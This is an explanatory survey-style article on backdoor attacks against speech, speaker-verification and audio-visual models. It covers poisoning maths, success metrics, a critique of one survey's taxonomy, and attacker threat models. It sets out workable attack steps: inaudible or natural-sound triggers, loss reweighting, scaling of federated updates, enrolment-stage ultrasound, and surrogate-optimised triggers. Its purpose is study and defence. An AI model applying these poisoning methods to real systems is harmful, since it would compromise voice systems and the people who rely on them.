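# Backdoor attacks on speech and audio-visual models, by poisoned examples or by fine-tuning the victim model

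## What is a backdoor in a speech or audio-visual model?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model that makes it give an output an attacker chose in advance whenever the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally. Early research on backdoors concerned image classifiers, but researchers have since built them into models that recognise spoken commands, transcribe speech, identify speakers and label video. An attacker usually plants the rule by altering some of the training data or the training process.

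A voice-controlled device might use a classifier that recognises ten spoken words, including "yes", "stop" and "off". The device's owner tests the classifier on recordings kept out of training, finds it is right about 95% of the time, and installs it. But whenever a short click, like a pen's, sounds during a command, the classifier outputs "off", whatever the speaker said. The owner's test could not reveal this because no test recording contained the click.

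This case is an illustration, but published experiments have used similar elements. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021) made a classifier that recognizes ten words output "off" in response to a 21 kHz pulse, which is too high for people to hear. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) used rain, a whistle and bird calls as triggers. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used 220-millisecond clicks to attack a model that identifies speakers rather than words.

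### From waveform to prediction

A digital recording is a list of numbers that trace the sound wave, with 16,000 numbers per second at a common sampling rate. For most command classifiers, software first cuts this list into short overlapping frames and computes how much energy each frequency has in each frame. Placed side by side, the frames form a spectrogram, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Many systems then compress the spectrogram into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. A bank of filters groups the frequencies into bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them, and a logarithm and a cosine transform turn the bands into a short list of numbers per frame. Koffas and colleagues used 25-millisecond frames starting every 10 milliseconds, so a one-second clip became a grid about 98 columns wide. A neural network uses such a grid to compute a score for each word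 and predicts the word with the highest score. A 220-millisecond click affects about a quarter of the columns.

Human experts hard-code these steps, as the overview *SoK* (2020) points out, whereas image classifiers almost always take raw pixels. A sound that the front end discards cannot activate a backdoor. When Xin and colleagues tried an ultrasonic trigger on command recordings, it mostly failed, which they attributed to the 16 kHz sampling rate, since recordings at that rate hold no frequencies above 8 kHz. Koffas and colleagues had to convert the same kind of recordings to 44.1 kHz before they could add their ultrasonic pulse.

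Other models learn their features. Some speaker-recognition networks take the raw waveform. Large speech models such as HuBERT and WavLM train on unlabelled audio by predicting what belongs in masked frames, and developers reuse the resulting features for many purposes. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, tested two such models on nine downstream tasks. In an audio-language model, a connector passes such features to a language model, which answers a written question about the sound.

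The tasks differ in their outputs. Command recognition, or keyword spotting, picks one word from a short list. Most of the command experiments here use the *Speech Commands* dataset (Warden, 2018). Transcription produces text of any length. Speaker identification picks one person from a fixed list, while speaker verification decides whether a voice matches a claimed identity, often for people who were not in the training data. Video action recognition names the action in a short clip, such as "running", from the frames and sometimes the soundtrack.

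### The formal account

One definition covers all of these. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, state it for speech recognition and note that it extends to other audio-visual tasks. Let $D$ be the training set, made of inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$. The attacker splits it into a clean part, $D_{clean}$, and a usually much smaller part to poison. A function $G$ adds the trigger $\sigma$ to each input in the smaller part and sets its label to the target label $y'$:

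$$(x', y') = G((x, \sigma); y)$$

The results are the poisoned examples, $D_{poisoned}$. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ of the model $f$ that give the lowest total loss $L$, the measure of how far predictions are from labels. Written as sums over the two parts:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{clean}} L(f(x;\theta), y) \; + \sum_{(x',y') \in D_{poisoned}} L(f(x';\theta), y') \right]$$

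If the attack works, the trained model satisfies $f(x;\theta^*) = y$ on inputs without the trigger and $f(x';\theta^*) = y'$ on inputs with it.

$G$ does not have to add a sound. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) uses one person's natural voice as the trigger, so the attacker leaves that person's recordings unchanged and corrupts only the transcripts.

Ordinary training learns the link between trigger and label because the link lowers the loss, and nothing in the training procedure identifies which examples an attacker made. Even a few poisoned examples can have a strong effect. Suppose the training set has 10,000 clips, 1,000 for each of the ten words, and the attacker adds the click to 100 clips drawn from the other nine words and relabels them "off". Under the usual cross-entropy loss, each example contributes $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the example's label.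 Suppose also that, partway through training, the model's output does not yet depend on the click, and the model gives $p = 0.99$ on each of the 9,900 clean clips and $p = 0.01$ on each poisoned one. The clean clips then contribute about 100 to the total loss and the poisoned clips about 460, so 1% of the data accounts for about four fifths of the remaining loss.

The poisoned clips contain different words and voices, and the click is the only thing they reliably share. A large network could memorise the 100 clips individually, but a single rule based on the click fits all of them and barely affects performance on the clean clips, which do not contain the click. Testing the network on new recordings with the click shows whether it learned the rule, because memorising the training clips would not help there. With 200 poisoned examples, Koffas and colleagues got success rates close to the maximum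 on test recordings in both of their convolutional networks, using a pulse that lasted only 20 milliseconds.

The trigger might disrupt any model, backdoored or not. As a control, *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) also gives triggered inputs to a clean model. The trigger hardly changed the clean model's decisions but reliably changed the poisoned model's.

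### Measuring a backdoor

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. In some set-ups the attacker adds poisoned copies instead of replacing the originals, which changes the rate only slightly. Clean performance is the backdoored model's accuracy, or error rate, on inputs without the trigger. It is informative only when compared with the same figure for a model trained on clean data. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the target output.

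That last definition inflates the success rate if the test includes clips whose correct label is already the target. Suppose the target is "off", the test set has 2,000 clips, 200 per word, and the tester adds the click to all of them. A clean model with 95% accuracy, unaffected by the click, labels 190 of the 200 "off" clips correctly. It mislabels 90 of the other 1,800, and if these mistakes spread evenly over the wrong answers, it labels 10 of those clips "off". It therefore answers "off" 200 times in 2,000, an apparent success rate of 10% with no attack. Without the "off" clips, the rate is 10 in 1,800, or 0.6%.

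| Model | "Success" with target-class clips counted | Attack success rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, 95% accurate | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor that works on half of the other clips | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Backdoor that works on 99% of the other clips | 99.1% | 99.0% |

(The two lower rows assume that a backdoored model answers "off" to every triggered "off" clip.) The error is nearly zero for strong attacks, so it barely affects reported success rates near 100%. It matters for weak attacks and for defences. A defence that removed the backdoor completely would still seem to leave a tenth of it in place. That floor depends on the number of classes, and would be about 50% with two classes of equal size, as in guessing a speaker's gender, and about 0.4% with 251 equally represented speakers.

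Papers differ on whether they count examples of the target class when calculating the attack success rate. *GDBack* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the target speaker's recordings so that the rate measures only what the trigger causes. *PBSM* (2022), an attack on command classifiers, does the same for the target word. Koffas and colleagues say they used the entire test set, which would give a minimum of roughly 10% for their ten-word results and 3% for their thirty-word results. In their phone test, however, they spoke only the nine non-target words. Wen and colleagues' formula excludes nothing. Xin and colleagues don't mention an exclusion but seem to have made one. Their failed ultrasonic trigger scored 2.45% on a ten-word model with 89.5% clean accuracy, whereas correctly recognised target words alone, if included, should have brought the rate to about 9%.

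Tasks without a fixed list of labels need other measures. For transcription, *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful only if the output matches the attacker's sentence exactly. It measures clean performance by word error rate, which is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words as a percentage of the words in the reference text. One backdoored model output "This is a malicious sentence." for 99.2% of triggered recordings, and its clean word error rate was 2.1%, compared with 2.5% for the unattacked model. In speaker verification, an attack succeeds if the system accepts an impostor as the victim. Clean performance is measured by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances are as frequent as wrong rejections.

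### What the attacker wants

Wen and colleagues say an attack should aim to preserve clean performance, succeed with few poisoned examples, and use a trigger that is hard to notice. The first aim is often the easiest to meet. The small network of Koffas and colleagues had 90.13% accuracy on ten words when clean and 90.14% on average with 80 poisoned examples. Raising the poisoning rate in the emotion-recognition experiments made the backdoor more reliable, but clean accuracy fell sharply at very high rates, which would give the attack away.

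The attack has to escape notice both when someone hears the triggered input and when someone inspects the training data. An inaudible pulse or an ordinary bird call is unlikely to make a listener suspicious, but it doesn't hide wrong labels. The running example uses dirty-label poisoning, meaning that the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples, so anyone who plays one of the 100 poisoned clips hears "stop" or "yes" where the label is "off". The training set now has 1,100 clips labelled "off", and an auditor who plays 20 of them at random has about an 85% chance of finding at least one with the wrong word.

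Clean-label poisoning avoids this. The attacker adds the trigger only to clips that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so $y' = y$. However, the model learns the trigger less strongly. The spoken word in an "off" clip already accounts for the label, so the loss is low without the click, and linking the click to the label reduces it little further. With dirty labels, Xin and colleagues achieved success above 90% on both of their networks at a poisoning rate of 2%. With clean labels, their convolutional network needed about 5% to pass 90%, and their recurrent network needed more. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *DRL-CLBA*, strengthen the link between trigger and label by altering target-class clips until their internal features in the model resemble those of triggered clips from another class.

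### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example also makes a model err through a small change to its input, but it requires no tampering with the model. The attacker searches for a perturbation $\sigma$ to a trained model's input $x$, small enough to escape notice, that makes the prediction wrong. This search keeps $\theta$ fixed, whereas in a backdoor attack the attacker chooses $\sigma$ first and training then fits $\theta$ to it.

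A backdoor attacker can choose a convenient trigger, such as a click or a dog's bark, and use it on any input. An adversarial perturbation depends on weaknesses the model already has, and it usually works on only one input. Universal adversarial perturbations are closer to backdoors, because a single pattern misleads a model on many inputs. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) calls these a kind of "ghost" backdoor, because even a clean model has them. The paper adds that the attacker cannot choose such a pattern freely, and that it usually succeeds much less often than a planted trigger. Unlike backdoors, older forms of data poisoning lower a model's accuracy across the board, so an ordinary accuracy test shows the damage.

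### How a backdoor gets in

*SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2024) describes three ways a backdoor can get into a speech model, all of which exist because speech models need more data and computing power than many developers have. A developer may train on a third-party dataset. Speech datasets often rely on volunteers, and a malicious volunteer can upload poisoned clips. A developer may pay an outside service to train the model, and the service can poison the data or change the training procedure. Or a developer may download a trained model that already contains the backdoor. Gao and colleagues add tampered software libraries, training shared among many participants, and changes to a model after deployment.

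The definition fits slightly less well when the victim downloads a model that already contains a backdoor. Yun and colleagues consider an attacker who plants a backdoor in a public speech model and publishes the result for others to adapt to their own tasks. This attacker cannot pick a target label because the labels for those tasks are not yet known. The chosen output is instead a fixed pattern in the model's internal features that carries no information about the speech. A trigger, such as a siren, produces this pattern, and any system built on the model then performs badly.

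The routes also differ in how much the attacker controls. Someone who uploads poisoned clips does not control the training, while a dishonest training service or model publisher controls both the data and the training. Wen and colleagues' two classes of attack, malicious example design and victim model fine-tuning, roughly follow this difference.

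## What separates malicious example design from victim model fine-tuning?

Wen and colleagues divide backdoor attacks by what the attacker mainly works on. In malicious example design, the attacker devises a trigger and prepares poisoned examples that contain it. In victim model fine-tuning, the attacker also manipulates how the victim model learns from those examples. The survey's table of attacks follows this division and labels each attack by how much the attacker knows about the victim model.

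Malicious example design is the larger class, with nine groups. Rhythm attacks change the timing of the speech, voice-conversion attacks make it sound like another person, and style attacks apply effects that change its overall sound. Spectrogram attacks put the trigger into the time-frequency picture of a recording, while steganography attacks hide it in the recording like a secret message. In the optimisation and adversarial-perturbation groups, the attacker computes triggers or poisoned examples instead of choosing them by hand. The stealthiness group covers attacks designed mainly to escape notice. The last group covers attacks in federated learning, where many participants each train a copy of a model on their own data and a server combines the results.

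Rhythm is something the attacker changes, stealthiness is a goal and federated learning is a setting, so many attacks would fit under more than one of these headings. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (2024) would fit in both the stealthiness and spectrogram groups, judging by its title alone. The overlap matters little as long as both groups belong to the same class. It matters more whether an attack belongs under malicious example design or with the five works that Wen and colleagues list under victim model fine-tuning.

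### Why the word "fine-tuning" does not settle it

Fine-tuning usually means further training an already trained model, often on a smaller dataset for a particular task. If the term covered any training on poisoned examples, every poisoning attack would count as victim model fine-tuning. The formal definition of a backdoor already includes this training, since designing a trigger doesn't create a backdoor until a model learns it.

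The narrower, usual meaning of fine-tuning doesn't work either. Suppose a volunteer uploads the 100 poisoned clips with the click to a public dataset. One developer uses it to train a small command classifier from scratch, and another uses it to fine-tune HuBERT, the large pre-trained speech model. Both models may end up with the backdoor. The volunteer did the same thing in both cases and may not know either developer exists, so it would be odd to put the two attacks in different classes.

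A more workable test is who runs the training and whether the attacker changes its loss, its schedule or the model's weights. The loss determines how heavily training penalizes each kind of error. The schedule covers the order of the examples, the number of passes over them, and which layers training updates at each point. The weights are the model's parameters, which an attacker can edit without any training. An attack that requires changing any of these belongs under victim model fine-tuning, while one that changes none of them is poison-only and belongs under malicious example design.

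A small change to the loss shows what is at stake. An attacker who controls the training code can multiply the poisoned part of the loss by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{clean}} L(f(x;\theta), y) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{(x',y') \in D_{poisoned}} L(f(x';\theta), y') \right]$$

Ordinary training has $\lambda = 1$. In the earlier example, 100 poisoned clips contributed about 460 to the loss when the clean clips contributed about 100. Ten poisoned clips would contribute only about 46, but with $\lambda = 10$ they would again contribute about 460. The attacker can then influence the model as strongly with a tenth of the clips, although a network can memorise ten clips more easily than a hundred. A volunteer could imitate the effect by uploading each of the ten clips ten times, but an auditor could find the duplicates in the dataset.

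The two parts of the test can give different results. For example, a dishonest training service controls the training, but it might poison the data and then train the model normally. *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020) covers attacks through poisoned data, which it calls the most restrictive setting for an attacker. It notes that these attacks can reach a victim through third-party data, training platforms or model interfaces. An attacker who runs the platform could do much more than poison data, but these attacks don't require that. It therefore seems best to classify an attack by the least control it needs, and to follow the second part of the test when the two differ.

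By that rule, Wen and colleagues are probably right to list *Stealthy Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Recognition Using Phase-Injection Hidden Trigger* under malicious example design. If the attacker only has to insert poisoned recordings, a data supplier could carry out the attack, although the abstract attributes the threat to malicious third-party platforms, which might suggest control over training.

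*Devil in the Room*, by Chen, Xu and colleagues, is harder to classify. The attack uses the acoustics of a room as the trigger, so nobody has to play a sound to activate the backdoor. A room's impulse response records how the room reflects a very short sound, and software can use it to make any recording sound as if it were made in that room. The attack creates poisoned examples during data augmentation, the step in which a developer makes altered copies of the training recordings so that the model copes with more conditions. Many developers augment data inside the training loop and produce new copies on every pass. An attacker who has to work there needs access to the victim's training code. If the attacker can instead make the copies in advance and upload them, the attack is poison-only. Wen and colleagues list the attack under malicious example design, which fits the version where the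 copies are made in advance.

### Attacks that change the model

Other entries under malicious example design are harder to justify. The aliasing backdoor alters layers of a trained network, and TrojanModel adds a small network to the victim model. Both attacks require access to the model itself and can't be carried out by uploading recordings alone, so by the test they belong under victim model fine-tuning. (An added network doesn't literally change existing weights, but it adds weights the attacker chose.) GhostB, which exploits how individual neurons behave, is less clear-cut. Poisoned data alone can shape how neurons respond, so GhostB should move only if the attacker has to set that behaviour through the training procedure or the weights.

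Federated learning causes trouble because control over the training is divided. Each participant trains a copy of the shared model and sends the server an update $\Delta_i$, the difference between the trained copy's parameters and the shared ones. In the simplest version, the server adds the average of $m$ updates to the shared parameters:

$$\theta_{new} = \theta + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta_i$$

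If a malicious participant only poisons their own recordings, averaging over 100 participants shrinks the effect of their update to a hundredth. But the participant also controls the update they send, so if they have trained a backdoored model with parameters $\theta_b$, they can send $100(\theta_b - \theta)$. The averaging cancels the factor of 100, and if the honest updates are small, as they tend to be late in training, the shared model becomes almost identical to $\theta_b$.

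In federated learning, poisoning one's own recordings is malicious example design, but scaling up the update manipulates the weights directly, even though the attacker never sees the other participants' data or runs the server. For vision models, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, classify attacks that replace the shared model in this way as model and parameter modification, and add that they often do better than ordinary data poisoning. Wen and colleagues obscure this difference by putting federated learning under a single heading within malicious example design.

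Whether an attack belongs under victim model fine-tuning depends on what it requires, even if it is new mainly in its trigger or in how it chooses the examples to poison, as some of the five works listed there are. PIBA, for example, stands for "position-independent backdoor attack" because its trigger works at any point in a recording. It belongs under victim model fine-tuning because it optimises the trigger and the victim model together during training. An attack that only chooses which recordings to poison, and then hands them over, would not belong there. The survey's summaries are too short to decide such cases, and its references are not always reliable. For PALETTE, an attack on video models, the text and the table give different reference numbers, so one of them leads to the wrong paper.

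### A backdoor planted at enrolment

Speaker verification has a stage between training and use that the test does not foresee. When a new user enrols, the trained network $f_\theta$ turns each of the user's $n$ recordings into a list of numbers, the recording's features. As *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* explains, the system stores the average of these as a profile of the user's voice:

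$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_\theta(x_i)$$

Later, when someone claims to be that user, the system computes a similarity score $s$ between the features of the new recording $x$ and the profile. It accepts the speaker if $s(f_\theta(x), v) > T$, where $T$ is a fixed threshold. Enrolment does not change $\theta$.

In *Enrollment-stage Backdoor Attacks on Speaker Recognition Systems via Adversarial Ultrasound*, Li, Ze and colleagues (2023) plant the backdoor during enrolment, whereas earlier attacks planted it during training. The attacker plays ultrasound near the microphone while the legitimate user is enrolling. Speech recordings at common sampling rates cannot normally capture ultrasound, but microphones respond slightly non-linearly, which shifts part of a suitably modulated ultrasonic signal into the frequency range of speech. This signal contaminates the enrolment recordings and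 the profile built from them, so the system later accepts both the user and the attacker.

A simplified calculation shows how one profile can match two people. Suppose the system uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for feature lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, with a threshold of 0.6. The user's and the attacker's voices have a similarity of 0.1, so an uncontaminated profile easily keeps the attacker out. If the ultrasound shifts the profile to a point halfway between the two voices, each scores $1.1/\sqrt{2.2} \approx 0.74$, so the system accepts both and the user notices nothing unusual. If only one in three enrolment recordings had the attacker's features, the user would score about 0.90 and the attacker about 0.52, which is below the threshold. The attacker therefore has to affect most of the enrolment session without knowing exactly when the user will speak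 or what they will say.

Wen and colleagues list this attack under malicious example design. This class fits better than the other, because the attacker corrupts recordings and doesn't change the loss, schedule or weights. But the recordings are not training examples, and the attack meets the definition of a backdoor only if the stored profile counts as part of the model. An auditor could examine the whole training set and every weight in the network without finding anything, because the backdoor is in one person's profile. Enrolling that person again, where the attacker can't interfere, would remove it.

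### MagBackdoor

The enrolment attack at least leaves something in the victim's system that later gives the attacker access. *MagBackdoor* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), also listed under malicious example design, does not. It uses "backdoor" to mean hardware, the loudspeaker in a phone or smart speaker, through which an attacker can get spoken commands into the device.

A loudspeaker contains a coil of wire suspended in the field of a permanent magnet. Normally, a changing current in the coil moves it back and forth, and an attached diaphragm pushes the air to produce sound. A changing magnetic field from outside can also move the coil. Liu and colleagues therefore built an electromagnet small enough to hide in a charging socket and varied its field in the pattern of a voice command. The loudspeaker of a nearby phone plays the command. The phone's microphone, often only millimetres from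 the loudspeaker, picks it up, and the voice assistant carries it out.

They checked the steps separately. In a simulation, a static magnetic field produced no sound, while fields varying at 6 and 8 kHz produced sound at those frequencies. At 8 kHz, raising the field strength from 0.02 to 0.08 tesla increased the maximum sound level from 107 to 114 decibels. They then exposed real components to a field that swept from 0 to 10 kHz. A microphone alone recorded only noise. A loudspeaker alone played the whole sweep, and a microphone placed next to it recorded the sweep. This rules out the field acting on the microphone directly. On 25 devices, including 16 smartphones and three smart speakers, the average injection success rate was 95%.

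MagBackdoor involves neither a poisoned example nor a change to a model. The attacker cannot install software or alter the device's settings, and the device has to be unlocked. Most importantly, when the attacker injects a command to transfer money, the speech recogniser recognises it correctly. MagBackdoor would also fail the clean-model control, because it works on clean models and there is no backdoored model to compare them with. The 95% measures how often a command gets into the device, so it differs from an attack success rate, which measures how often a trigger changes a prediction. MagBackdoor belongs with other ways of injecting voice commands, such as ultrasound or modulated light, and the survey probably includes it more because of its name than its method.

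### Other ways of sorting the same attacks

Other surveys classify attacks differently. *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* (2024), by Yan, Lan and Yan, covers speech recognition and speaker recognition. It sorts attacks by several factors, including the target system and the properties of the attack, and assesses the methods against a common set of criteria. The target system is a natural starting point for someone who runs a voice-login service, since attacks on transcription are mostly irrelevant to them.

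Abbasi and colleagues first classify attacks by injection stage, the point at which the backdoor enters. They distinguish dataset poisoning, modification of the model or its parameters, and injection at inference, when the model is already in use. They then classify the same attacks by trigger type, labelling strategy, the way the network represents the backdoor, and the task. They accept that one attack can appear under several headings. Classifying by injection stage has some of the same problems as the two-class division. For example, they discuss one attack on image classifiers, which trains a generator to make a different trigger for every image, under both dataset poisoning and injection at inference. Their inference heading also includes perturbations that need no access to training, which resemble adversarial examples more than planted backdoors.

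*A Survey of Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by how much of the model they train. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight, parameter-efficient fine-tuning updates only a small share of them, and some attacks need no fine-tuning, for instance because they place poisoned examples in the prompt. The distinction matters for language models because many users lack the computing power to update billions of weights. Some of the survey's classifications are also unexpected. It lists BadEdit, which directly edits a small number of parameters, under full-parameter fine-tuning, along with PoisonedRAG, which adds false texts to a database that the model consults and involves no training. The survey also mentions an older division into data poisoning and weight poisoning, which is close to the test proposed above.

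The ultrasonic attack by Koffas and colleagues poisons the data but does not change the training procedure, which makes it convenient for comparing the schemes. The right-hand column of the table shows a hypothetical variant in which a dishonest training service uses the same pulse but also multiplies the loss on poisoned examples by ten.

| Basis of the scheme | Ultrasonic pulse, normal training | Same pulse, attacker changes the loss |
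|---|---|---|
| Two classes, with the test above | Malicious example design | Victim model fine-tuning |
| Target system and attack properties | Speech recognition, inaudible trigger | Same target and trigger |
| Injection stage | Dataset poisoning | Dataset poisoning or parameter modification |
| Share of the parameters trained | Full-parameter fine-tuning is the nearest heading | No change |

For the variant, the entry for the injection stage is uncertain because the service both poisons the data and delivers a tampered model. The attack by Koffas and colleagues fits the scheme for language models only loosely, since they trained small networks from scratch rather than fine-tuning. But training changes every parameter whoever chooses the loss, so this scheme does not separate the two versions. Of the four schemes, only the two-class division separates them cleanly.

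That is a good argument for keeping the distinction, provided the test decides the difficult cases. The test is also easy to apply, because a paper's method section usually makes clear whether the attacker changed the training procedure. Abbasi and colleagues' scheme is harder to apply because it requires describing how a network represents a backdoor. That means examining the trained network, and many papers on audio attacks report only success rates and clean performance.

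The division also corresponds to the choice developers face between using third-party data and outsourcing training. A developer who buys only data can inspect the recordings and decide how to train on them, while one who outsources training may receive only the finished model. For vision models, Abbasi and colleagues report that cleaning the dataset stops many attacks that use wrong labels and visible triggers. To guard against tampered weights, developers need to check where the model came from and examine the weights themselves, because the training data may contain no sign of the attack.

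## What must the attacker know and control?

Wen and colleagues label each attack in their table white-box, gray-box or black-box. These labels suit attacks on finished models, such as adversarial examples. Such attacks leave the model unchanged, so they differ mainly in how much the attacker knows about it. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and the weights, and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient shows how to adjust each of the 16,000 numbers in a one-second recording to bring the output closer to the one the attacker wants. A black-box attacker can only submit recordings and see the final output. A gray-box attacker is in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights.

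Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, tried six attack techniques on commercial voice systems and found that white-box attacks were ineffective in black-box conditions. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly altering a recording many times and observing how the output changes. But an accurate estimate takes at least 1,000 queries, and services tend to limit how many one user can send.

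### Why the labels fit backdoors poorly

Someone who poisons training data acts before the victim model is trained, so they can't know its final weights. At most they know the architecture, the rest of the training data, the training procedure and, if the victim plans to fine-tune a public model, the starting weights. A pure data-poisoning attack therefore can't be white-box in the sense of having the victim model's gradients.

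A larger problem is that the terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe only what an attacker knows about a model. To plant a backdoor, the attacker must also be able to influence how the model is made. Someone who downloads the public speech model HuBERT is a white-box attacker because they know all its weights, but they have no influence over the copies other people use. A volunteer who contributes recordings to a dataset may be a black-box attacker who knows nothing about the models developers will train on it, yet they can affect all of those models.

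Attackers who target commercial voice assistants are limited mainly by what they can control. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers typically have no direct access to the training data, which makes backdoors much harder to plant. Knowing everything about an assistant's network would not give an attacker that access.

### Six parts of an attacker's capability

A description of an attack is more informative when it states separately whether the attacker knows the victim model's architecture or weights, and whether they can add or alter training audio, change its labels, control the training, edit the finished model, and affect the input when the model is in use.

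Attacks differ in how much of the training audio the attacker must have access to. *FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the ultrasonic attack by Koffas and colleagues as relying on an attacker who can modify the whole training set, although 200 poisoned clips were enough in the experiments. FlowMur needs only clips of the target class. An attacker who controls the audio may not control the labels, because the people who record speech are not always the people who label it. For example, a company might commission recordings of a fixed list of words, so the supplier would control the sound but not the text attached to it.

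An attacker who runs the training can usually see and change both the architecture and the data, and hands over the finished weights. An attacker who edits a finished model needs its weights but may need no training data, as with the aliasing backdoor.

Papers often pay less attention to how the attacker reaches the input. The attack is easiest when the attacker can process a digital file before the model receives it. Triggers that transform the speech itself, such as a change in pitch, generally require this access. As Lan and colleagues note, the attacker must have the recording first, which rules out attacks on live speech.

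An attacker who can only play a sound in the room doesn't know what the user will say or when. Yun and colleagues therefore require a trigger that works over any speech, from any starting point, and after passing through a loudspeaker and a microphone. They also rule out sounds loud enough to drown out the speech, because these would disrupt a clean model too. The attacker has the least control in the "opportunistic" attack, whose trigger is an everyday sound likely to occur near the victim's device. This attacker needn't be present but may have to wait a long time for the sound.

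### The survey's labels beside the threat models

A threat model is what a paper assumes the attacker can know and do. The table compares the threat models of eight attacks with the survey's labels. The attacks include the video attacks in *Look, Listen, and Attack* (Hammoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and two that the survey does not list: GDBack and the attack on audio-language models in *Hidden in the Noise* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The entries for PIBA and the opportunistic attack mainly follow Lan and colleagues' account.

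| Attack | Survey's label | What the attacker knows | What the attacker changes beforehand | What the attacker does at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammoud and colleagues | White-box | The training data and the architecture | Data, labels and training | Alters the video or its sound |
| FlowMur | Gray-box | The task and the clips of one class | Clips of that class, but not their labels | Plays a sound |
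| PIBA | Gray-box | The victim model and all its training data | Data, labels and training | Plays a sound |
| Opportunistic attack | Gray-box | The victim model and data from several classes | At least data and labels | Nothing |
| FAB, by Yun and colleagues | Gray-box | A public model's weights, but not its original data or its later uses | Retrains and republishes the model | Plays a sound |
| MagBackdoor | Black-box | Nothing about the model | Nothing | Drives the loudspeaker with a magnetic field |
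| GDBack | Not listed | Nothing about the model | A small share of the clips and their labels | Filters the recording |
| *Hidden in the Noise* | Not listed | The whole model and some training data | Data, labels and possibly weights | Alters the recording |

The white-box label fits the attack by Hammoud and colleagues because their threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the victim's model. In their scenario, the victim gives the training data and the architecture to an outside trainer, then checks the delivered model only on a private validation set. The attack itself needs less access, since it poisons 10% of the videos and switches their labels, which a data supplier could do. The survey also lists it under malicious example design, which fits because the attack doesn't depend on unusual training.

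In FAB, the attacker has all the weights of the public speech model and retrains it, so the attack is white-box with respect to that model. The label "gray-box" fits only if the victim model is the system that a developer later builds on top, because the attacker knows neither that system's task nor its training data. The attacker also lacks the public model's original training data and two components used only in its pre-training, which developers often keep private. The label is defensible, but it obscures the attacker's complete control over the retraining.

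The label is harder to defend for PIBA, the position-independent attack. According to Lan and colleagues, its attacker controls the victim model and can modify the entire training set, which would make it white-box by any common definition. FlowMur has the same label, although Lan and colleagues designed it to avoid those requirements. FlowMur's attacker knows nothing about the victim model except its task. In the terms used for finished models, that is close to black-box, unless access to one class of the training data counts as partial knowledge.

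Wen and colleagues don't settle such cases, because they don't define the labels in their background section or their discussion of backdoors. They assume only that a backdoor attacker can access either the training data or the training process. Their table of adversarial attacks has the same "capability" column and the same three labels, so they may have carried the scheme over. They apply the labels inconsistently in that table too. They label an attack built on a simulation of Amazon Alexa's wake-word detector gray-box, but they label an attack on video-language models black-box even though it also relies on a stand-in model. In the backdoor table, 16 of the 24 rows are gray-box, so the label does little to distinguish the attacks.

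More recent papers vary in how clearly they state their assumptions. GDBack, from 2026, states them clearly. The attacker can filter and relabel a limited share of the recordings but has no access to the model, and the victim does the training. Lin and colleagues call their attack white-box and give the attacker full access to the model, but no control over training details such as the loss and the architecture. This restriction has little effect, because they also let the attacker alter the weights directly. The attacker could retrain a copy with any loss and copy the resulting weights into the model. Their experiments use less access than the threat model allows, since they put triggers into 5% of the training data for their main benchmark.

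*SPBA* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes its attack as poisoning-based, but the method also rebalances the clean and poisoned parts of the loss during training. With several triggers in one model, each trigger needed roughly 250 to 350 poisoned clips under ordinary training and 90 to 130 with the rebalancing. An attacker who can only supply data should expect to need the larger number.

### FlowMur: an attack with limited knowledge

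FlowMur shows how an attacker can make up for missing knowledge. Lan and colleagues wanted a trigger computed to suit the victim model, because such triggers work better than sounds chosen by hand. But the best trigger depends on the backdoored model, which in turn depends on the trigger it was trained on. PIBA solves this by optimising the two together, which requires control over training. FlowMur instead replaces the victim model with a surrogate that the attacker trains on their own computer.

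The attacker collects an auxiliary dataset for a similar task. In the main experiment, the victim's classifier recognised ten English words, and the auxiliary data contained 25 other words. The attacker then adds the clips of the target word, which they can access, and trains a surrogate model on all 26 words, only one of which the victim's classifier also recognises.

The attacker then keeps the surrogate's parameters fixed and searches for the trigger. Let $\delta$ be a short waveform, $y_t$ the target label, and $\text{Add}(x, \delta, \tau)$ the clip $x$ with the trigger added at time $\tau$. The search minimises the surrogate's total loss over all clips and positions:

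$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{sur}} \; \sum_{\tau} L\big(f_{sur}(\text{Add}(x, \delta, \tau)),\, y_t\big), \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

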